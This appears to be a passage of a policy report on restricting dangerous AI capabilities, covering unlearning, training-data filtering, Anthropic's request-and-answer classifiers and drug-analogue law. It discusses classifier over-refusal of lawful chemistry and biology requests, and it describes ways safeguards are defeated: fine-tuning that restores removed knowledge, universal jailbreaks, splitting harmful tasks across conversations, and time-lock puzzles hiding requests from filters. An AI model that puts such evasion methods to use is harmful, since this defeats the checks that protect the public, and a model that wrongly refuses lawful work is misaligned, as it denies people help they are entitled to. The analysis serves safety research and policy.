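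In the Wikipedia experiment, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain the knowledge that had been removed. A model whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed the same amount, but this method kept more of those neighbouring subjects. The method made training on general knowledge about 6 percent slower. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because their models were far smaller than commercial ones and ordinary biology is not weapons knowledge.

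A developer has to use that method from the start of training, so it can't be applied to models that already exist. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to every layer, trained the router to send hazardous text to them, and then deleted those experts. They tested the method on Qwen3.5 and two other recent models, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

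Qwen3.5's biology score fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, it rose to only 42.8 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for RMU alone. These figures overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. Deleting the experts lowered the score to only 62.9 percent, and a round of RMU then lowered it to 32.4 percent. Jin and colleagues also left the new experts attached during fine-tuning, so the experts could absorb any returning knowledge before being deleted again.

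A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the model doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced model directly, as such a user would, its score rose to 63.0 percent, even though they had left life science out of the fine-tuning data. Someone trying to recover the knowledge would include that material. The method therefore protects fairly well against accidental recovery during the developer's own work, but nobody has shown that it withstands a deliberate attack.

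### Making the subject harder to learn again

Two methods from late 2026 aim to slow relearning. One is gradient sealing, developed by Li, Wang and colleagues. It works on gates, the units inside a model that let signals through or hold them back. A gate barely responds to training when its input is strongly negative. The method trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden text to see which gates open, then pushes those gates in the original model towards the unresponsive range. At the same time, it suppresses forbidden answers, as ordinary unlearning does.

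On WMDP biology, a sealed version of Zephyr-7B scored 34.1 percent after a fine-tuning attack, compared with 65.4 percent for an undefended model. But a model treated with RMU scored 34.8 percent under the same attack, so sealing did barely better than RMU. RMU's good result is surprising given the failures that Łucki and Jin and their colleagues found. One possible reason is that the attack lasted only 150 updates, too few to tell a strong defence from a weak one.

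The other experiment used facts about invented authors, which the models could not have learned before, and covered six models with one to nine billion parameters. For most of the smaller models, sealing reduced what an attacker could teach by a few points. For the largest, the effect depended on whether the defender had guessed which facts the attacker would use. Without a defence, that model scored 91 for reproducing the forbidden answers. Sealing cut this to 45 when defence and attack used the same facts. When they used different facts about the same authors, the sealed model scored 93.

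In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with suppression during pre-training. They remove the fifth of the training text that is most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting a sample of the most medical documents. As in the token-filtering study, medicine stands in for a dangerous subject. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

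| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering alone | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, attackers needed over 20 times as much text to overcome DETER as to overcome filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. This advantage grew with each increase in size, which is encouraging, though Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model and trained each model only once. On medical exam questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest attack.

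All the models still recovered quickly. The largest DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, which is about 0.01 percent of its pre-training tokens and far less than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack a model protected by filtering alone. The results probably differ so much because the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens needed for the model to predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, and it can get much of the way there by learning vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which a model has to learn one by one from its new training material. DETER may well make dangerous facts harder to relearn too, but we can't tell how much harder from the factor of 20.

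### Which capabilities a developer can leave out

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, and a model that never reads them has no other way to learn it. Filtering doesn't work for behaviours such as insulting people or trying to comply with a harmful request, they suggest, because these take no special knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis fits the experiments so far.

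On this view, the details of particular pathogens are among the best candidates for a ban on a capability, because few users need them and few of the training documents contain them. Removing them can still weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects. In the biology experiments by Jin and colleagues, subjects close to the target, such as medicine and genetics, made up 15 percent of a general knowledge test but accounted for more than half of the lost marks. A developer could give approved virologists access to a complete model and release only the reduced one to the public, as Li and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues suggest.

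Cybersecurity is a harder case, because people who defend networks need much of the same knowledge as those who attack them. A developer can lower a model's score on questions about attack tools, as Jin and colleagues did, but writing malicious code draws on general programming skill, which customers want models to have. Removing cybersecurity knowledge may also weaken skills that seem unrelated. When Jin and colleagues removed it from Google's Gemma 4, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71 to 54 percent, although later fine-tuning restored most of the loss.

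To limit sexual images of real people, a developer can leave nude photographs out of a model's training data, which should make such images less convincing. The developer cannot leave out the general skill of filling in part of a photograph, because ordinary editing needs it. Anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge needs only nude photographs, which are far easier to find than expert material on pathogens. None of the experiments here involved image models, so how quickly one would relearn this knowledge is unknown.

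The other bans in earlier sections cover even more general skills. Comforting someone and judging whether an employee sounds angry both rely on an ordinary understanding of language. China's censors could keep accounts of the Tiananmen protests out of a model's training data, but planning a petition takes mostly the same skills as planning a village fete. For capabilities like these, a law can realistically control only how a model is used or what it outputs.

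### Whether a regulator could check a claim of removal

Suppose a law required developers to remove knowledge of how to enhance pathogens before releasing a model's weights. A low score on WMDP would be poor evidence of compliance, since an unlearned model can score near chance and then regain the knowledge after a little fine-tuning. The regulator would itself have to fine-tune the model and test whether the knowledge returned. In a related argument, Jin and colleagues say researchers should judge a model as the developer delivers it, after all its later training, rather than straight after unlearning.

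Such a test could also give the law a threshold, which Schwab and colleagues found in none of the 127 prohibitions they collected. The law might require a model to stay below a certain score after training on a certain number of tokens. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, because an attacker can always train for longer. A pass would also show only that the regulator's own attacks had failed. O'Brien and colleagues likewise concede that attacks they didn't try might well be more effective against their models.

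The regulator would need its own secret text for the test, because the largest model in the gradient-sealing experiment resisted the text its defenders had prepared for but not other text on the same subject. If the text contained real weapons knowledge, the regulator would also have to keep it secret for safety, storing it securely and letting only a few trusted people use it. Harmless substitutes like the WMDP questions avoid this danger, but the regulator then has to assume that a model without the substitute knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. The 122 unpublished questions support that assumption for one unlearning method in two models from 2023.

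Data filtering also leaves records that a regulator could check. A developer could show the regulator its filter, the share of documents it removed and a sample of what remained. The regulator could then search the sample for documents that the filter should have caught. At present outsiders cannot do this. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering harmful material, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it judged the result. Even with full records, the regulator would have to trust that the released weights came from the filtered data. A fine-tuning test would help, because a model that had been trained on the missing papers should relearn their contents faster than a model that had never seen them.

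Removing the knowledge could also affect who is responsible for what a modified model does. If a law on biology borrowed "significant technical modification" from the EU's rule on sexual images, and courts judged significance by the effort involved, a developer that had filtered its data would have a better defence than one that relied on refusal training. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about the cost of good material, the developer could argue that the user needed expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to modify the model.

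A successful check would apply only to the model the regulator tested. Open-weight models that already contain the knowledge will stay on people's computers, and a developer in a country without the law can release another. The requirement would do the most good if the countries with the leading open-weight developers adopted it before those developers' models became much better at biology than the ones people already have.

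## Filters on the requests and answers of hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can run a filter on every request and answer instead of removing dangerous knowledge from the weights. The EU's ban on sexual images lists such filters among the safeguards a provider may need, and China's standards require them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of two generations of a filter meant to stop answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

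### From a written rule to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first generation of these classifiers. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. The "constitution" is a rule written in ordinary English that defines the two categories. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry or household cleaners.

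The classifier needs many labelled examples to learn the rule. The researchers used a language model without refusal training to write questions and answers on the subjects in the constitution, both forbidden and permitted. Software then translated and reworded these examples and added known ways of disguising a request, so that the classifier would learn to recognise a subject in many forms. Including the permitted subjects made the filter over 40 percent more robust. If the rule changes, the researchers can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without collecting requests from real criminals.

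The finished filter has two classifiers. One reads the request and can block it before the model starts to answer. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token t, it estimates p(t), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off as soon as

p(t) > τ

The provider chooses the threshold τ. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more lawful ones. During training, the researchers penalise the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate p(t) and the correct verdict on the whole answer, which teaches it to react early. In a test on 10,000 answers to attack attempts, the filter cut off 117 too late.

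Blocking an answer doesn't stop the user from trying again, so the provider also needs to record blocks, review the suspicious ones and close accounts. For example, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

### Tests of the first generation

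Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 outsiders to break it. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They had to get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant got answers to only six questions across all their reports.

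The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell when one is wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the novice completes each step with a probability of 95 percent when the answer is fully detailed and 50 percent when it has half the detail. The filter lets through full answers 60 percent of the time and half answers the rest of the time, which matches the best participant's results. The chance of completing one step is then

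0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8 percent without the filter to about one in 470,000 with it. Sharma and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and it probably overstates the filter's effect, because a real person who fails at a step can ask again. But it shows why an imperfect filter may still do a lot against weapons. It would do much less against sexual images, where one success is enough to harm someone.

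The prototype refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The researchers then built a cheaper, less sensitive version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. Without the filter, 86 percent of the attacks succeeded. With it, Anthropic reports, 4.4 percent did, so the filter blocked about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

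In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for chemistry. Among 1,000 everyday chemistry conversations, the filter blocked 3.4 percent in addition to the 3.6 percent that the model itself refused. It also wrongly blocked 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem seems to be the classifier's poor understanding of advanced chemistry.

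The 95 percent figure comes from the company's own collection of attacks. The figure is more convincing because the collection included thousands of attacks built with techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training examples. But *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of filters for a related problem, warns that standard tests can overstate robustness when the test examples are too similar to the training examples. A fixed collection also cannot test the filter against a person who adapts to it.

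### A cheaper second generation

In further tests of the first design, attackers adapted by exploiting the fact that one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request. The new filter was harder to bypass but needed 50% more computation.

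To reduce the computation needed, they run a much simpler check first. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers at every layer, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange seems. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds very little computation. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion.

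The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The first stage can also flag exchanges more readily, since it only sends them for a closer check rather than refusing them.

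The table compares the first design with three later ones. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter | Testers' attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
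| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The extra computing that filters require has fallen sharply. Anthropic says its final system adds roughly 1 percent when it guards Claude Opus 4.0. A regulator could therefore expect a large provider to run such a filter, since the provider could hardly argue that it was too expensive.

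The gain in security is less certain. At the first design's failure rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The third design's rate would have produced fewer than two weaknesses, so these results can't show that the final system is more secure than the third. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the third design, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

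The reduction in over-blocking also depends on the baseline. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of traffic. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design and adjusted its threshold, it refused 0.073 percent, so the new architecture itself reduced refusals by about a third. The probe alone was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, which again suggests that scientists are wrongly refused more often than the average shows.

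### How filters hold up in service

Not all other companies match these results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, tested leading models with widely available jailbreaks on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Robustness varied substantially across companies and subjects. Several models failed the group's minimal standard, which requires only reasonable, state-of-the-art protection against a set list of readily available attacks. Developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and hacking, so FAR.AI expects their safeguards on other subjects to be weak too.

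Rathi and Radford are more pessimistic about filters in general. They point to earlier attacks that got past the classifiers on hosted models with easy-to-find jailbreaks, and they argue for filtering the training data instead. The evidence on Anthropic's later classifier designs is more favorable, but it covers a few kinds of weapon and comes mostly from Anthropic.

Even a good filter also has to be running to enforce a ban. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but a regulator who tested only the classifiers would have missed the gap. The first bounty programme also had a problem outside the filter itself, where a fault in the surrounding software let participants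 receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to this fault.

Providers also change their filters as customers complain. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic made its top model, Claude Fable 5, block about 85 percent fewer biology requests. The company wanted to reduce wrongful blocks, but it still barred virology and toxicology work that could serve both medicine and weapons. A reduction that large suggests that the filters had been denying biologists a lot of legitimate help.

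### Small error rates and large numbers

An example with invented figures shows why over-blocking is hard to avoid. A provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 seek the prohibited output. If the filter misses 5 percent of these and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest, it stops 950 prohibited requests and about 100,000 permitted ones each day.

| | Requests | Let through | Blocked |
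|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the prohibited output | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Lawful | 99,999,000 | about 99,899,000 | about 100,000 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the blocked requests are real attempts. Reviewing every block by hand, at one minute each, would require about 210 people working eight-hour days. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* makes the general point that harmless requests dominate real traffic and even a modest rate of false alarms can make a safeguard unusable.

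The result depends heavily on how common the unlawful requests are. If one request in 100 sought the prohibited output, as might happen with an image generator during a craze for undressing people in photos, over 90 percent of the blocks would be correct, but 50,000 prohibited pictures would get through every day. The same filter would look much more accurate to its operator even though the people in the pictures suffered far more harm.

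Persistence makes a filter weaker than its error rate suggests. Someone who may try 50 times, with each try independent of the others, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If the 1,000 unlawful requests came from 20 people who each tried 50 times, about 18 of them would get the output.

Account bans lower the chance of success. If the provider closes an account at its third blocked request, a person gets at most three tries, and the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. About three of the 20 people would then succeed. If the ban comes at the first block, the chance is 5 percent. But these figures assume that a banned person stays away. Someone who uses three accounts in turn, with three tries on each, has a 37 percent chance, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks who opens an account.

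Banning accounts also makes a filter's mistakes more harmful. Suppose every lawful user sends ten requests a day. If the provider banned anyone who had ever had three requests blocked, about 70 percent of lawful users would lose their accounts within a year. If it required all three blocks to fall within a single day, it would wrongly ban about one in ten million lawful users each day. The shorter period protects lawful users well but misses more of the offenders who spread out their requests.

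That reassuring figure depends on the false assumption that wrongful blocks fall on people at random. If a filter wrongly blocked 26 percent of questions as difficult as those in GPQA, a chemist who asked ten such questions a day would have about an even chance of being banned on the first day. Providers therefore have good reason to have a person review the conversations before closing an account, which is practical because repeated blocks are much rarer than single ones.

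Assuming that attempts are independent overstates some attackers' chances of success and understates others'. A person who keeps making the same crude request may never succeed, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure. Once someone finds a method that works, it may keep working for everyone they tell until the provider repairs the filter. Providers can at best make such methods rare and short-lived.

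### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can be perfect. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a forbidden way when it runs. A filter would have to do this to block all malicious code and allow all harmless code. They acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and so not strictly to real computers, but antivirus companies face the practical version of the problem every day.

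Their second result concerns filters that check only the answer. If an answer's meaning can depend on something only the user knows, a harmless-looking text might carry forbidden content, so a filter would have to block everything to guarantee that none gets through. The proof assumes that the model can follow any instruction for transforming its answer and that the user can reverse the transformation. It also assumes that the filter does not use the request or the model's internal state. Anthropic's second-generation filter uses both, so this result does not apply to it, although the filter could still fail for other reasons.

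The third argument, which is harder to answer, is that a person may be able to split a harmful task into harmless parts, ask for them in separate conversations and combine the answers. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has no reason to block any of these answers, because each is permissible. Blocking the harmless parts too would make the model useless for much ordinary work.

How much this matters depends on what the person already knows. In the extreme case, the parts could be single letters. A model that supplies letters has not helped anyone write a forbidden text, because a person who knows the right order already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that someone who splits a task has to know how the parts fit together and which requests will produce them. An expert might save time by splitting a task, but a novice who needs the model to supply the plan is much less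 likely to succeed. The filter therefore remains most useful against novices, the group that worried Sharma and colleagues.

A provider can also look across conversations. If one account asks for several parts of the same dangerous process over a month, a reviewer may notice the pattern even though no single request would trigger a block. This requires the provider to keep and search its customers' conversations, which reduces their privacy, and it cannot detect what the same person asks another company's model. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, controlling access and monitoring users as well as judging text.

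Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a different kind of limit. They prove that for some models, no efficient filter on requests can tell harmful ones from innocent ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little time to make but a fixed and much longer time to solve. A standard example is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

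where n is the product of two large prime numbers. This takes t squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before, so using more computers does not help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut.

In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful request inside text that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. The filter cannot solve the puzzle in time because it has to use much less computation than the model; otherwise, the provider might as well use the filter in the model's place. If the puzzle is secure, the filter cannot distinguish the text from an innocent request.

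The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. Someone would have to build a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned out to be real before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a fair warning for a company that filters a model it did not train and does not trust, but less of a concern for a provider that trained the model itself and has no reason to teach it such behaviour.

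Ball and colleagues also prove that filtering answers can be intractable, even for a filter that runs longer than the model. The result applies to harm that nobody can easily recognise from the answer. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. Nudity in a picture is much easier to detect, but the EU's ban depends on whether the person shown consented, which no filter can determine from the picture. A cautious provider has to block all realistic nudity or obtain proof of consent.

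They conclude that a provider cannot guarantee safety with filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic's probe has such access, so it falls outside the main theorem. This does not prove that the probe is secure, but it suggests that adding it was an improvement. None of these results gives a failure rate for an actual filter, and the perfection they rule out is unnecessary under a law that requires only adequate safeguards.

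These filters work only if the provider controls the machine that runs the model, since anyone who has the weights can run it without the filters. Work by Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) indicates that answers from a model with safeguards can also help to train one without them.

### When lawful and unlawful requests are nearly the same

A filter against chemical weapons can work because most chemists never need to ask how to make such weapons. In software security, however, a company that wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may type the same request and need the same answer. If the requests are identical, a filter that blocks 95 percent of those from attackers also blocks 95 percent of those from defenders, and changing the filter's threshold changes both rates equally.

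The provider can still allow requests at the earlier stages and refuse them at the later ones. Explaining a flaw and writing a fix helps defenders more than attackers, while a finished tool for breaking into a named company's network mainly helps attackers. But this rule also blocks security staff who build such tools for testing, and attackers can still get useful information from the answers it allows.

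A provider could also verify a customer's identity and employer, ask their purpose, and then apply a looser filter to their account while keeping closer records of its use. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls of this general kind, which treat trusted and untrusted users differently. Verified access would help most where over-blocking is concentrated on a few users, which average rates don't show, because a chemist whose requests are often blocked could apply for it. It would also help the police identify the customer if an account were misused.

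Credentials show what someone does for a living, but not what they intend. The users whom Anthropic blocked over possible biological weapons work were scientists, and some might well have passed a credential check. Criminals can also steal a trusted account. A strict scheme would exclude students, independent researchers and self-taught people who look for software flaws in their spare time, many of whom do useful work. Virologists tend to belong to institutions that can vouch for them, but in software security a provider would often have to decide for itself whom to trust, which would give a private company something like the power to license a profession.

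Cryptography, the design and analysis of ciphers, may be the hardest case. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

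The same statement defends the companies' own tests on the ground that ciphers become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A filter that blocked every attempt to break a cipher would therefore block the work that makes ciphers trustworthy, and leave that work to the few companies with unfiltered models.

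The terms "new" and "widely used" narrow the restriction sensibly, since a student can still learn how people broke an obsolete cipher. But both terms are hard for a classifier to apply. An attack usually begins as ordinary mathematics, and even an expert may not know whether a result about prime numbers threatens a real system until someone works out the consequences. Ball and colleagues' result on filtering answers concerns this kind of harm, which a reader cannot easily recognise in the text. A provider could block whole areas of mathematics or admit only verified cryptographers, but a university mathematics department would have good reason to object to either.

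Besides filtering, Anthropic and OpenAI support the government's call to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They also point out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research, so a rival's model could find the same weaknesses whatever filters they install. Their safeguards need to delay new attacks only until enough of the internet has replaced the old ciphers.

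## Drugs and chemical weapons: lists, look-alikes and bans by purpose

A filter against new attacks on ciphers has to detect something that nobody has seen before. Drug law has had a similar problem for decades. If a law bans a molecule by name, a chemist can often change the molecule slightly and sell an unlisted substance with much the same effect. Legislators have tried several broader definitions, which differ in what a prosecutor has to prove about the substance.

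| How the law describes the drug | Example | What the prosecutor has to show |
|---|---|---|
| By name | United Nations drug schedules | It is the listed chemical |
| By similarity | US Analogue Act, 1986 | It is "substantially similar" to a listed drug |
| By chemical family | HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025 | It differs from fentanyl in one or more of the ways the Act describes |
| By effect | UK Psychoactive Substances Act, 2016 | It can affect the mind, and no exemption applies |

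The Chemical Weapons Convention takes yet another approach and asks why someone has the chemical.

### Named lists and the drugs just outside them

A drug schedule is a list of controlled substances, usually grouped by how harmful they are and whether doctors use them. Its great advantage is certainty, because a laboratory can identify a listed molecule and a seller or researcher can look it up. It also hinders little research, because everything it does not name stays lawful.

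But chemists can also use a precise list to design drugs that fall outside it. Officials call these new psychoactive substances, meaning drugs that affect the mind and were outside the international schedules when they appeared. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), from the European Union's drugs agency, counts 1,050 of them at the end of 2025, including 50 that European countries first reported that year. UNODC (2026), the United Nations drugs office, put the worldwide total at 1,525 in August 2026.

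These totals overstate the market's variety because they include substances that have since disappeared. European seizures in 2024 included about 400 of the substances counted, and five made up almost 90 percent of the quantity that EU law enforcement agencies reported.

Listing a drug can take longer than the drug stays popular. HHC, a chemically modified relative of the active ingredient in cannabis, appeared in Europe in 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis. The United Nations placed HHC under international control in December 2025. By then, European countries had identified 40 semi-synthetic drugs of this kind, and sellers now offer two close relatives, HHC acetate and HHC-P, as replacements. UNODC puts the average life of a new substance on a national market at under two years, so a three-year listing procedure will often finish after the drug has left the market.

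A replacement can also be more dangerous than the drug it imitates, since neither buyers nor doctors know much about it. EUDA reports that in 2025 dealers increasingly passed off one new stimulant as another, and poisonings rose.

### The trouble with "substantially similar"

The US Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986 so that prosecutors would not have to wait for each new drug to be listed. Courts treat an analogue of a tightly controlled drug as a Schedule I substance, the most restricted category, if the seller intends people to consume it. The Act defines an analogue by a chemical structure "substantially similar" to the listed drug's and a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, including an effect that the seller only claims or intends.

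Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. Two molecules can have similar structures but very different effects in the body. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued in its Supreme Court brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that federal appeals courts were applying several markedly different tests, partly because scientists had not reached a consensus. Defence lawyers have an interest in stressing the confusion, but the statute does leave the question to a jury with little guidance.

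The case concerned Stephen McFadden, who supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that imitate drugs like cocaine. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth in marketing them to the owner, but often labelled them "not for human consumption", a phrase taken from the Act. The label was meant to change the product's legal status without changing the product, like calling an AI therapist a wellness companion.

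The trial judge told the jury to convict if McFadden had knowingly sold a substance with effects substantially similar to those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this was not enough. According to the opinion, as published by FindLaw, the government has to prove that the seller knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made a difference.

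McFadden had also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the court adopted his stricter reading. The justices replied that the statute was clear on this point, and that requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness anyway. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with part of the reasoning, since knowing the name of an obscure drug may say little about its legal status. He mentioned dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that people also take for pleasure, and invited readers to guess which one was controlled. (It is hydrocodone.)

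The knowledge requirement protects a shopkeeper who believes that a powder is lawful, but it also lets careful sellers dispute what they knew. The Act hinders laboratory research very little, because it applies only to substances intended for human consumption. Its weakness is that prosecutors may have to argue about similarity again in each case. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has stated that this can make control less effective than listing a substance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

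### Banning the fentanyl family

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that hospitals use to treat pain. In February 2018, the DEA temporarily placed a whole class of its chemical relatives in Schedule I. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act).

The Act describes five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. With a few exceptions, mainly for drugs listed elsewhere, it bans any substance that results from one or more of them, even if nobody has made it yet. The Attorney General may publish a list of examples, but a substance that fits the description is illegal whether or not it appears there. A chemist can check a new molecule against the description without deciding what "substantially" means.

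The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. Some may be inactive, and others might make useful medicines. The Congressional Research Service notes that people can lawfully make or possess Schedule I substances only for federally approved studies. A class ban can therefore make it harder to find out which of the chemicals should be banned.

Congress tried to reduce this problem. Scientists can use a shorter procedure if they have funding from certain federal departments or the drug regulator's permission to investigate a new medicine. Those already registered for similar research can start 30 days after notifying the authorities. For the others, the authorities have 45 days to register them or explain why they should not be registered. Researchers who already hold a Schedule I registration can also keep working with a substance the government has just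 added to the schedule, provided they apply within 90 days.

These changes help, but a chemist without such funding or permission must still follow the ordinary procedure. The Act also lacks a fast way to release substances that prove harmless, which other bills would have created.

The effect of the American ban alone is hard to judge because China, a major source, banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2019. EUDA believes that controls in Europe and in source countries helped reduce the number of new fentanyl derivatives. These derivatives have largely disappeared from the European market since 2019, but different opioids have replaced them.

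### Nitazenes, and then orphines

Nitazenes have a different chemical skeleton from fentanyl, so a ban on drugs chemically related to fentanyl doesn't cover them. Some are hundreds of times more potent than heroin. European countries detected 380 tablets containing nitazenes in 2022, about 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024. Many looked like prescription medicines, so the people who took them may not have known what they contained.

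The United Nations still lists nitazenes individually. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) announced controls on two of them from May 2026. By then, laboratories had identified 25 nitazenes in Europe. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and EUDA reports preliminary evidence that this ban may substantially reduce the supply to Europe.

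The likely successors are the orphines, which have yet another chemical skeleton. UNODC (2026) reported in May that detections of orphines rose after China's class ban. Ten countries had found the most common one, cychlorphine, and laboratories had detected it in 78 people who died of overdoses in the United States and Britain. Most had also taken other drugs, so cychlorphine may not have been the only cause.

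The timing does not prove that the ban caused the change. Orphines were already spreading in 2024, when European authorities seized over five kilograms of powder containing them. Laboratories also find more of a drug once they know to look for it. But China had controlled ten individual nitazenes before it banned the class, and EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* had warned that this might push the market towards orphines. The successive moves from fentanyls to nitazenes to orphines also make it likely that the law played a part.

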